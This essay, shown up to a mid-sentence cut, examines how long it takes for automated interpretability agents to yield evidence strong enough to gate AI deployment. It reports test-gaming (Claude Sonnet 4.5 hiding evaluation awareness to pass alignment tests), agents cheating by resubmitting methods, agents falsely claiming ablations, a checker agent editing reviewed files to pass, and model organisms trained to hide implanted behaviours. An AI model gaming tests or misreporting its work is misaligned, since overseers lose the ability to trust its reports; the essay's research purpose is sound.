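# How long it takes to turn automated interpretability into safety assurance

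## From an interpretability finding to a deployment decision

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model, as opposed to what it outputs. Much of the interest in it comes from safety, because a model may behave well during testing and badly afterwards, and examining its internals might reveal this before anyone relies on it. AI agents may soon do most of this research. If they start before anyone builds dangerously capable AI (AI that could do catastrophic harm if its goals were bad or its users malicious), the timing looks favourable for safety.

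The agents may still come too late to help. Before a finding can settle whether a company may use a model, researchers must test the method behind the finding, decision-makers must accept that kind of evidence, and auditors must examine the model in question. These steps take calendar time, and a dangerous model may already be in use before they are complete.

### What a finding looks like

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that a training process adjusts until the outputs are good. Developers therefore choose how the model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

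As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called the layer's activations. Most interpretability findings are claims about these activations. The simplest tool for studying them is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from the activations. Early probes detected properties like sentence length or grammatical category; a safety researcher might train one to detect whether the model takes its current task for a test. A high score from the probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, and Barez and colleagues stress that researchers must be careful about what they conclude from presence alone.

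A *feature* is a pattern of activity that stands for a concept. Single neurons seldom stand for one concept, because a model has more concepts than neurons, so most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated things. Researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to separate the activity into many distinct, ideally understandable features. *The Urgency of Interpretability* is an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He reported that the technique had found over 30 million features in one mid-sized model, including one for hedging or hesitating. He guessed that even a small model might hold a billion concepts or more, which would make the 30 million a small fraction. Researchers can also experiment on features. When Anthropic's researchers artificially strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought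 up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is much better evidence that the feature matters than a probe score would be.

A *circuit* is a group of features that together carry out a piece of reasoning. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".

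Newer findings can come as plain sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together, one to turn an activation into a text description and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed cases where the model believed it was under evaluation and did not mention it. The researchers acknowledge that the training rewards descriptions for being useful to the second copy and does not directly reward them for being true, so they had to corroborate their findings with independent methods.

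Findings like these have already changed how people read a safety test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay from Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, describes an example involving Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's interpretability researchers located a direction in the activations that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. The two figures might well lead to different decisions about release. Deciding which to believe takes a separate research project to check that the intervention really removed the awareness and did not produce the new behaviour as a side effect. The essay identifies this check as the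 core difficulty of such work.

### Agents and gates

An interpretability agent is an AI system that plans, runs and writes up interpretability experiments on another model. It might guess what a feature stands for, strengthen or remove the feature, compare the other model's outputs with its guess, and revise the guess.

Alignment research, which tries to make models behave as intended, shows how far such agents have come. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten kinds of failure, such as privacy violations, one at a time. It repeatedly searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models. For all ten, it found fixes that improved the benchmark scores without making the models less capable. In an earlier result on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, agents outperformed human researchers on the problem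 of training a strong model with only a weaker one as supervisor. In interpretability, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their description tool to agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, and those agents did better than agents without it.

In each of these successes, the agent had a score showing whether it had succeeded, which much interpretability work lacks. Someone had planted the flaw in the misaligned model, so there was a known correct answer to check against. Nobody has such an answer for a new model straight out of training.

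A deployment gate is a rule that forbids using a model until specified evidence has been provided. That evidence must amount to assurance, meaning that it is strong enough for a decision-maker to rely on. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) illustrates how an interpretability finding can reach such a decision. The company reviews a model before using it internally, and it argues that its models are safe through eight claims. One is that severe misalignment that appears across all contexts and has gone unnoticed is very unlikely. Four further claims support it. Three concern experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, and the training processes behind the current models, and the fourth is based on the company's alignment assessment of the models themselves. Interpretability findings, such as a probe reading or a feature, contribute to that assessment, so at present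 they provide part of the evidence for one of the four supporting claims and affect the decision only indirectly. If a deployment gate depended on interpretability evidence, that evidence would have to be much stronger.

### Required time and available time

*Required time* is the calendar time from the arrival of capable interpretability agents until their findings can operate a deployment gate. It has three parts:

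- $V$, the time to validate the method, which means finding out how often it catches real flaws, how often it raises false alarms and where it breaks;
- $A$, the time until the people who run the gate accept this kind of evidence;
- $a$, the time to audit the particular model that is waiting at the gate.

If each part starts only when the one before it has ended, the work takes $V + A + a$. Where parts overlap it takes less. Decision-makers can begin to study a method while researchers are still testing it, for instance. Writing $R$ for required time,

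$$R \le V + A + a.$$

*Available time*, $T$, runs from the same starting point until the first use of dangerously capable AI. The one-off condition for interpretability agents to help is then

$$R \le T.$$

That sum counts only work, and auditors cannot begin work on a model that does not exist yet. There is therefore also a per-model condition. If $w$ is the time between the end of a model's training and its first use, the audit has to fit inside it:

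$$a \le w.$$

Validation and acceptance mostly need to be done once, though a new kind of model may require revisiting both. The audit must be repeated for every model.

Safety evidence can come too late even when capable interpretability agents arrive well before a dangerous model is used. Suppose, as an invented example, that the agents arrive in month 0 and a company first uses a dangerously capable model in month 14. If validation takes nine months, acceptance six and the audit two, in sequence, the evidence is ready in month 17, three months after the company starts using the model.

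If the decision-makers start early, so that acceptance overlaps with the last four months of validation, the total falls to 13 months and the one-off condition holds with a month to spare. But if the company doesn't finish training the model until month 13, the method is ready in month 11 and can't be used for two months. The audit then runs from month 13 to month 15, but the model goes into use in month 14. Faster validation wouldn't help, because the audit would still end in month 15 even if $V$ were zero. Only a shorter audit, a later release or an early start on checkpoints (saved versions of the model from partway through training) would help.

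Both conditions concern only time, so a method can meet them and still be poor. $V$ also has no guaranteed end, because researchers must start over if a method fails its tests. If the conditions aren't met, unvalidated findings can still suggest where to look, as they did with Sonnet 4.5, but they are not enough to justify the deployment decision.

### The race of 2025 and the goal for 2027

Concern about timing predates capable agents. In April 2025 Amodei described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". He hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would have a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He expected such scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models, which is close to a deployment gate in the sense used here. On the field's current trajectory, he would "bet strongly"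 on reaching this goal within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought, in the same essay, that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, the scan would arrive three to nine years after the systems it was meant to examine.

To narrow the gap, Amodei proposed that more researchers work on interpretability and that governments require companies to disclose their safety practices, though he thought it too early to mandate the scans themselves. He also suggested that export controls on chips might give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could spend making interpretability more reliable. Anthropic also set a target that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027 (Gülen, 2025, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*). That is years earlier than Amodei's forecast for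 the full scan, and he did not define "reliably" or "most".

He wrote in a footnote that interpretability should serve as an independent check on training, like an exam whose questions the student has not seen. If developers repeatedly run the check during training and adjust the training each time, the model gradually learns to pass it. Developers can therefore repeat an audit only sparingly before a release.

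Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied soon afterwards in a personal capacity. He no longer believed that interpretability offered a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The case for it starts from a real weakness of behavioural tests, which is that a deceptive model can give testers the answers they want. Nanda objected that people then forget to ask whether interpretability has equally deep weaknesses, and he thought it did. The tools miss things and make errors, and progress is hard to measure because there is no ground truth. Models seem to contain a long tail of messy special-case rules beside their cleaner structure, and most of the best results came from small or outdated models. A capable model might also learn to arrange its internal workings so that the tools could not read them.

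The hardest problem Nanda raises is that finding no signs of deception in a model tells researchers little. They may have missed it, and nobody knows how much of a model one has to understand before "we found nothing" becomes reassuring. A finding that permits a release therefore needs a method that would have caught the flaw had it been there. This makes $V$ much longer than for a finding that stops a release, which only needs to be right about the flaw it reports. Nanda concluded that interpretability should be one of several imperfect defences.

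He made one exception. He thought it reasonably likely that AI systems would carry out the equivalent of thousands of years of expert interpretability research before superintelligence, and he hedged because he did not feel able to reason about what would happen then. Such a workforce could, for example, inspect every feature of a sparse autoencoder in detail. The exception is large, but it covers some of his objections better than others. More labour seems able to reduce the problems of missed features and of moving to bigger models, but it does not by itself provide correct answers to check findings against, or show that a search which found nothing was thorough enough.

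Well before any such workforce existed, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported in a December 2025 essay that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim because progress had been disappointing. The team would now measure its work by tasks with checkable results. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, summarised Nanda's view by saying that the field's most ambitious vision "is probably dead".

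Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the company's team historically aimed mainly to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year has turned to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This is partly because reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

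It is only partly clear what this means for the 2027 goal. In an update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* on 19 October 2026, Anthropic wrote that all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes about each model, include evidence from interpretability. Such wide use would have looked like a lot of progress in April 2025, but the goal was reliable detection, and the update gives no figure for how often the methods catch a problem that is really there. Such a figure would come from tests on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Anthropic had tested its alignment arguments on model organisms, but less extensively than it had planned. It also retired the current form of the roadmap's broader alignment goal, which was due on 1 October 2026, while it reconsiders which goals are useful. The 2027 goal is separate, and its deadline is four weeks away on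 a strict reading and a little over a year away on a generous one.

In Amodei's race between interpretability and AI capabilities, capabilities have kept roughly to his schedule. In June 2026 Amodei expected his "country of geniuses" if scaling continued for another year or two, and by September he said "We need to slow down", in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). In its roadmap, Anthropic calls it plausible that its systems could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Lindsey's 6 to 18 months, counted from December 2026, end between June 2027 and June 2028.

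## Which validation steps must happen one after another

Agents could do most of the work of validating a method, but $V$ will shrink less than in proportion to their number if some of the steps are serial. A serial step cannot start until another has finished, so adding agents does not shorten the sequence.

Suppose a team has trained a probe to detect hidden goals and wants a deployment gate to rely on it. The team first has to state precisely what the probe does, such as catching 95% of models with a hidden goal and falsely flagging at most 1% of the others. It then needs test models already known to have or lack a hidden goal, and a blind test in which whoever runs the probe does not know which are which. The probe will probably fail on some of them. The team works out why, redesigns the probe, and then tests the new version on fresh models. After that, it tries the probe on a frontier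 model (one of the most capable in existence), and outsiders repeat the work.

| Step | What it mainly waits for | Would more agents help? | Would faster agents help? | Would more computing power help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the claim | Thinking, and a human judgement about what the gate needs | Hardly | Yes | No |
| Obtain test models | Training runs | A little, with the design | A little | Yes, down to the length of one run |
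| Test blind | Experiments on the test models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Find the failures | Thinking, and sometimes an event in the world, when the method fails in use | Yes, if a search can find them | Yes, if a search can find them | A little |
| Redesign | The list of failures, then thinking | A little, by trying several designs | Yes | A little |
| Retest on fresh models | New training runs | A little | A little | Yes, down to the length of one run |
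| Try it on a frontier model | Scarce computing power and access to the model | Hardly | Hardly | Yes |
| Outside replication | Access, then human judgement | Yes, once outsiders have access | Yes, once outsiders have access | A little |

### Where the time goes

Agents can write down a claim quickly. In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment on alignment failures, each agent wrote a short paper about its method before training anything, and the system froze the text so that nobody could adjust the claim to fit the result.

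Making a claim precise enough to test is harder. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent to explain parts of circuits that human experts had already explained. The experts had described one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text) as attending to the previous token (a word or part of a word). The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. It is hard to say whether the agent or the experts' label was wrong, because nobody had specified how often a head must behave this way for the label to apply.

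Published circuits also make poor tests because an agent may already know the answers. Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, could list one famous circuit's components and their functions from memory, yet it did not mention recognising the task during its analysis. A blind test therefore needs models whose workings no agent can have read about. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* Each implements a known program, so the researchers knew the roles of all 163 components. A company with enough chips could train 84 such models at the same time, but it would still have to wait for the slowest run.

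Khan and colleagues had an agent study each component by observing it, forming a hypothesis and testing that hypothesis with an intervention. They ran the agent on four different language models, and the best one picked the right role out of five for 79% of components. The stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations. Their failures came later, from incomplete test plans, code that crashed or hypotheses they never resolved. Newer models probably write better code, but incomplete test plans are a more serious problem because the agent moves on as soon as its own test seems to support its hypothesis.

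Many agents can study different components at once, but the rounds of experiments on each component must run in sequence. The agent that Haklay and colleagues built needed an average of 4.5 rounds per component, and each round depended on the results of the one before.

Agents are already good at finding failures and at replication. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner et al., 2026) describes an agent that reruns the code behind an interpretability result and checks whether the conclusions follow. On 30 pieces of research, some by agents and some by people, it caught 67 of the 87 problems that human experts found, plus 51 they missed. The experts needed 2.2 hours per piece on average, while hundreds of agents could check hundreds of pieces in parallel. The agent does need to run the code, because its agreement with the experts fell from above 80% to about 45% when it could only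 read.

More checking by agents helps only if people can trust the checks. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on the same project, Tan (2025) said that the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them, and that the team did not yet know how to evaluate its own evaluating agent. Copies of one model also tend to share blind spots, so a hundred replications by the same model are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent ones.

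A redesigned method needs fresh test models because repeated scoring on the same models makes the results less reliable. Anthropic excluded 2.4% of its agents' 1,601 runs for cheating, and some of those agents had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping that noise would raise its score. Even an honest team runs a milder version of this risk when it picks the best of many designs using the same models. The team can train spare models in advance, but if the first test reveals an unforeseen kind of failure, it can only build models to test for that failure afterward.

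The frontier trial is hard to skip because methods that work on small models may not work on frontier ones. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, tested methods for supervising a strong model with a weaker one. It scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Nine agents closed 97% of the gap in five days, while two of the human researchers had closed 23% in seven. These models had at most 4 billion parameters. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. In Anthropic's later experiment, the agents' fixes did carry over to models up to 4.7 times larger, but the largest had only 14 billion parameters.

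### Amdahl's law

Computer designers have long known how serial steps limit a project. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing speeds up by nearly as much. His paper contained no equations. In the notation of Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, the formula that now carries Amdahl's name is

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{s + p/N},$$

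where $s$ is the share of the time that goes on serial work, $p = 1 - s$ is the share that workers can divide among themselves, and $N$ is the number of workers.

Take a validation project that lasts 12 months, of which nine can be spread over workers and three cannot. If a hundred agents make the first part a hundred times faster, the project takes

$$\frac{9}{100} + 3 = 3.09 \text{ months}.$$

That is about 3.9 times faster overall. An unlimited number of agents would save only the remaining 0.09 months, or less than three days. If the agents also do the serial part three times faster, the project takes

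$$\frac{9}{100} + \frac{3}{3} = 1.09 \text{ months},$$

which is 11 times faster than at the start. Once a hundred agents are at work, speed on the serial steps matters far more than additional agents.

The split between nine months and three is invented, and good figures for the real split may not exist. Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, says in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that researchers have barely studied how far AI research can run in parallel. The formula also overstates how much parallel agents would shorten the nine months, because it assumes that they never duplicate each other's work. Wen and colleagues found that agents left to choose their own directions soon converged on a few, and that agents progressed much faster when each started from a different direction.

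Gustafson thought people misused Amdahl's argument. On a machine with 1,024 processors, he and his colleagues achieved speed-ups of more than 1,000 on three practical problems whose serial share was between 0.4% and 0.8%. Amdahl's formula allows a speed-up of only about 200 with a serial share of 0.4%. His explanation was that people who get more processors usually run a bigger problem in the same time instead of the same problem in less time.

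A validation team could do this too. In the same 12 months, a hundred agents could do the serial work plus 900 months' worth of parallel work, testing far more models and kinds of flaw. The evidence would still take 12 months to arrive, but the broader testing would help with Nanda's hardest problem, that a search which finds nothing is weak evidence.

### Soares on serial time

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drew a similar distinction for alignment research in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). He was arguing against researchers who justify work that speeds up AI by saying that it helps alignment even more. In his toy model, solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year chunks. The other 100 are split into four parts that each take 25 years, no matter how many people join. Suppose artificial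 general intelligence is 26 years away. If some work brings it two years closer, none of the four 25-year parts can be finished in time, even if that work also completes all 900 parallel person-years.

Soares classed theory as serial work, because a field may have to raise a new generation of researchers before anyone finds the right concepts. His clearest example of parallel work was close to interpretability. He thought a large number of people could study an artificial mind at once if they had good enough tools for seeing inside it. If so, much interpretability research would suit agents.

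One respondent argued that parts of interpretability are serial too, because researchers first have to discover how to interpret transformers and then build on what they learn. Another pointed out that all of Soares's examples were mathematical or theoretical, and that engineering speeds up much more readily when people join, as it did in wartime. A defender of Soares answered that alignment was not yet an engineering problem, since nobody knew what solving it would involve even in principle. Another objection was that putting serial work first makes sense only if someone can tell which work is serial, and the results of parallel work may be needed to reveal that. Some respondents expected AI to progress more slowly from human-level to superhuman, so that techniques good enough for one generation of models could help align the next.

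Most of the validation chain looks like engineering. Each step needs the output of the one before, so the steps must happen in sequence, but the waits are probably days or months, not decades. Redesign can be less predictable. If the probe missed hidden goals because its training examples were too narrow, agents might fix it in an afternoon. But if models do not represent goals in a form that any probe can read, the team needs a new idea about how models work and can't predict how long it will take to find one.

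### How agents could shorten the serial part

Soares was writing about human researchers, and AI agents would differ from them in more than number. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, stresses that AI labour would be fast as well as plentiful. Trammell adds that new copies can start with everything the others know and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Agents might also develop better judgement about which experiments to run, and they could free up the few people whose decisions the chain depends on. In an answer to *How to parallelize "inherently" serial theory work?*, Brendan Long suggested taking every other task off the lead researcher, including mowing the lawn.

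In Anthropic's August experiment, five agents together proposed 151 to 221 methods per failure for nine of the ten alignment failures, in at most 48 hours each. Each agent completed 30 to 44 rounds of roughly one to one and a half hours, and every round included a literature search, a write-up, a code check, training and scoring. Few people could complete thirty such rounds in two days. On average, the agents overtook the best human ideas after six hours, but the comparison favors the agents because the human researchers had up to eight hours for an idea and could not revise it after seeing results.

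The rounds were this short partly because each training run took about 30 minutes on a single chip. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of parallel agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. But a training run in their own set-up could take almost two hours, so a ten-hour project would have room for about five such runs in sequence, regardless of the number of agents. More generally, Trammell points out that extra computing power allows more streams of experiments at once, but that shortening any one stream requires a technological advance such as faster chips.

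Agents can also prepare for several possible results. While the blind test of the probe is running, one group could redesign the probe on the assumption that it misses rare goals, and another on the assumption that it mistakes role-play for a hidden goal. Each group could train fresh test models for its version. When the result comes in, the right redesign may be ready. But the number of paths to prepare for grows quickly, since five possible outcomes in each of three rounds make 125. A company could afford that with small models but hardly with frontier ones, and the preparation is useless if nobody anticipated the actual outcome.

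Better judgement might also reduce the number of rounds. Roughly,

$$V = c + kr + f,$$

where $c$ is the time to state the claim and obtain the first test models, $k$ is the number of rounds of testing and redesign, $r$ is the length of a round, and $f$ is the time for the frontier trial and outside replication. The invented example in the previous section had nine months of validation. Say that these consisted of one month at the start, six rounds of a month each, and two months at the end. Halving the number of rounds would reduce the total to six months. If each round also took a week instead of a month, the total would be about 3.75 months, of which three are the beginning and the end. The whole path to the gate in that example, with acceptance and audit, would then take just under 12 months instead of 17, and the company would first use the dangerous model in month 14.

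There is good evidence that rounds can be made shorter, but not much that fewer are needed. In the circuit experiments of Haklay and colleagues, an agent that designed its own experiments did about as well as a model that received a fixed batch of results and answered in one pass. Parkhamchuk and Payne found something similar for features in *Automating interpretability with agents*. Their agent ran causal experiments and revised its explanations but only matched the standard automated pipeline. They wondered whether the agent was not good enough or the scores had a ceiling. If the scores had a ceiling, better agents would not score higher either.

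### Checking progress automatically

Some alignment researchers hope to remove much of the waiting with a better way to score interpretability methods. They argue that a good method should help predict facts about a model that are hard to discover from its behaviour but easy to check. One such fact is how well the model could perform with the best possible prompt. Another is whether a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards, will also work on other requests.

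One agent would develop a method on one set of tasks, then apply it to the model without seeing the test tasks. A second agent would attempt the test tasks once with the method's output and once without it. The score would be the improvement in accuracy and the computing power saved. No human would have to judge whether an explanation sounds right, so agents could work on improving the score day and night.

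Interpretability suits this approach better than most alignment research. Its experiments run entirely on computers, and researchers can intervene on a model to test whether a claim holds. The *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, describes a planned pipeline that starts with a hypothesis about a model and ends with edits whose outcomes have been verified. Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating research that experiments or formal methods can check, and less so about conceptual work, which people evaluate mostly by thinking about it.

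*Agentic-imodels* (2026) demonstrates an unattended loop for much simpler models. A coding agent repeatedly rewrote a program for interpretable regressors, which predict a number from data, and scored each version on two automatic metrics. The researchers instructed the agent never to stop and ask whether to continue. They also told it not to write the answers to the interpretability tests straight into the program, which suggests that they saw this as a real danger.

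If the argument is right, the blind test, the search for failures, the redesign and the retest become one loop that runs without people. During development, tasks that a computer can check by brute force would also take the place of test models that have planted flaws. Part of the wait would move to the start, because someone has to design the tasks and make sure that a good score means something. Wen and colleagues expect evaluation design to become the bottleneck in alignment research generally. Anthropic's researchers, for instance, used a benchmark in their experiment only after validating it extensively.

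A deployment gate depends on questions that brute force cannot answer. A model with a hidden goal may reveal it only in circumstances nobody thought to try. Another model could judge whether behaviour looks suspicious, but agents that optimise against a judge tend to learn its weaknesses. So the score would have to come from tasks with clear answers, in the hope that methods which do well on them also work on hidden goals.

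Such transfer is uncertain even between ordinary tasks. When researchers moved the agents' best weak-supervision method from chat to other subjects, it closed 94% of the gap in mathematics but only 47% in coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. A team would therefore still need a blind test on model organisms with hidden goals, followed by the frontier trial and outside replication. Automatic verification could give the team a much better starting probe, perhaps one that passes in a single round. In the example with week-long rounds, passing in one round would cut validation from 3.75 months to 3.25.

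## Building models with known answers to test interpretability agents

A blind test of an interpretability method works only if somebody already knows the right answer. Agents need such tests more than people do, because an agent can write a confident report whether or not its experiments support it. In one case Bai and colleagues checked, an agent was studying how a model picks the right name after "John gave a drink to". The agent concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its circuit, but by its own calculation the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, when a complete circuit would retain about 100%. Chenhao Tan, presenting the same project, described agents that claimed to have run ablation studies (experiments that switch off part of a model to see what changes) when their code contained none.

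A second agent can catch such errors by rerunning the code. But this mainly tests whether the report agrees with its own data, and a report that does can still be wrong about the model. The second agent also has to be checked, because in early runs it sometimes edited the files under review so that they would pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues could judge its reliability only by comparing it with three human experts. All three had co-written the paper, and each piece of research had only one human reviewer.

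Checking an interpretability agent's explanations eventually requires ground truth, a known correct answer, which is rarely available for real models. Nobody can look up what a feature is for, and finding out would take the same kind of method that is being tested. Two correct explanations can also describe the same component at different levels of detail.

Researchers have four ways around this. They can reuse explanations by human experts, build small networks that run a known algorithm, test whether changing something inside a model has the predicted effect, or implant a flaw in a model.

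### Explanations from human experts

Published circuit analyses are available immediately, but a new one typically takes several researchers a long time to produce. Haklay and colleagues tested their agent on six published analyses, with circuits of 8 to 64 components. The agent explained each component, and another language model, GPT-5, chose the expert description that best matched each explanation. By this measure, the agent looked competitive with the experts.

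The measure had other problems besides doubtful expert labels and the agent's memory of one famous circuit. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of remembering the same circuit. The agent could also guess the answer. Claude Opus 4.1 ran no experiments but still proposed an algorithm for tracking which object is in which box that resembled the published one. Researchers have documented only a few kinds of circuit behaviour, so an informed guess has a good chance of being right.

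Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled data into the agent's experimental results to test how much it relied on them. The agent's score hardly moved until more than 70% of the data was scrambled, then fell steeply. The fall means the agent was not just reciting from memory. It is less clear why the score held up until then. The agent may have interpreted the results correctly despite the noise, or filled the gaps from memory.

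They also tried scoring groupings without an answer key. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, the experts' groupings between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's between −0.13 and 0.07 on average. The swap test needs no human judgement and runs on any model, but it only checks which heads belong together, so the agent could group them perfectly and still describe their job wrongly.

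### Networks with a known algorithm

Khan and colleagues' 84 small transformers, each running a known program, avoid most of these problems. Small networks also train quickly, so a team could probably produce a new batch within days.

These small networks are a poor stand-in for a frontier model. Khan and colleagues' agent had to choose among five possible roles for each component, while a frontier model has millions of features and no list of roles. A frontier model may also contain the messy special-case rules that Nanda described, which are unlike any tidy program. Success on the small networks is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a frontier model, though a method that fails on them is probably not ready for anything larger.

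Weight-sparse transformers are more natural than networks built to run a chosen program because they learn from ordinary data, but their training forces most of their connections to zero, which makes it easier for people to trace circuits by hand. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, report that their agent recovered neurons that human analysts had already identified in such a model. The answers used to check the agent therefore still came from human analysis.

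### Predicting the effect of a change

An explanation of a feature predicts what the model will do if someone strengthens that feature. Researchers can test this prediction by *steering*, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. The test works on any model whose internals they can access, and usually takes minutes.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) used steering to score ten agents. Each agent received a concept, such as Portuguese or tax filing, and had to find the feature that best represented it among 131,072 candidates in one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model. Each agent attempted all 20 of these tasks three times. The researchers compared the agents' choices with features that experts had selected. One score measured selectivity, or how well the feature's activity separated texts that express the concept from similar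 texts that don't. Another measured how much more strongly the model's answers expressed the concept under steering.

The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 on selectivity, close to the experts' 98.9, but 31.5 on steering, where the experts scored 57.8. A benchmark that measured only selectivity would have made the best agent look almost as good as the experts.

Some agents misread their own measurements. Claude Opus 5 tested a candidate Portuguese feature on a Portuguese sentence and its English translation. The feature responded more strongly to the English (4.50 against 3.81), but the agent submitted it anyway. GLM-5.2 chose a feature for clinical symptoms that fired strongly on a medical history with no symptoms, and dismissed the response as negligible in its report. But Claude Opus 5 was careful on another task, where it rejected a candidate for "cat" after finding that the feature also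 responded to "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter".

The experts' features are a weaker standard than ground truth. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol found a different feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the experts' choice (88.8 against 85.0). But Sol's feature scored only 4 out of 100 on a third measure, which is higher for features that are among the most active in their layer. Whether Sol's answer was wrong depends on what someone wants the feature for. Even the experts' features often moved the output only partway, so steering can also fail when the explanation is right.

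For a deployment gate, the bigger limitation is that a causal test only examines features someone has already picked out. It can support the claim that a feature represents Portuguese, but not the claim that a model has no hidden goal.

### Scores that reward the wrong explanation

A bad scoring method does more harm when agents do the research, because they optimise whatever it measures. Parkhamchuk and Payne encountered this problem when they compared their agent with Delphi, the standard pipeline for labelling features. Delphi gives a language model texts that activate a feature and prompts it to describe the feature. To score the description, a language model uses it to predict which sentences and words will activate the feature.

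Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 of Delphi's explanations by hand, and 19 failed their criteria. Their own agent still averaged slightly less than Delphi on 27 features, 81.6% against 83.8%. Human interpretability experts who explained the same features with a full set of tools averaged 67.6%.

The individual cases suggest that the scoring was at fault. One feature responds to "so far", "thus far" and "to date". Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on predicting sentences, while a human expert's explanation that listed all three phrases scored 59%. A feature's strongest activations often follow a clean pattern, but more than 98% of its activations are weaker and much noisier. Experts who tried to cover these had to add qualifications, and the scoring model apparently applied the longer descriptions less accurately. But some of the experts' explanations may really have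 been worse. Parkhamchuk and Payne claim only weak evidence that the scores have a ceiling.

Their agent learned to optimize its explanations for the score. In one run, it rephrased an explanation 45 times to try to gain two points and did no further investigation. It rarely used its steering tool because better describing a feature's effects did not raise the score. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and Delphi. Running a thousand agents to maximize this score would probably produce short, incomplete descriptions that score well.

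Comparisons between versions of an explanation can mislead too. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent wrote an explanation, revised it up to four times and ranked the versions on seven metrics, four of which depend on a language model's judgement. With one original and four revisions, a random ranking would put a revision first 80% of the time. A revision came first for 79% of features when Gemini 2.5 Pro powered the agent, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini, so the first two results are close to chance and the third is below it. The revisions may still have been better in ways the metrics missed, and the individual examples look convincing. Steering would have been a more independent check, but it was optional and did not count towards the ranking.

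### Models with implanted flaws

Model organisms come closest to testing what must be known at a deployment gate. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 of them from a 70-billion-parameter model. They implanted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that the model behaved this way.

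Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, which would make a test far too easy. The researchers therefore trained them again to resist confessing, using a weaker and a stronger method. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of implanting them and two ways of suppressing confessions gives 56 models.

Language models write the training data, and the training adjusts a small add-on instead of all the weights. Once a team has the pipeline running, a new batch probably takes days or weeks. The bigger cost may be the number of models. Take again the claim that a probe catches more than 95% of models with a hidden goal and falsely flags fewer than 1% of the others. A probe that caught exactly 95% would get 59 flawed models right in a row about 5% of the time, and a probe with a false-alarm rate of exactly 1% would pass 299 sound models without an error equally often:

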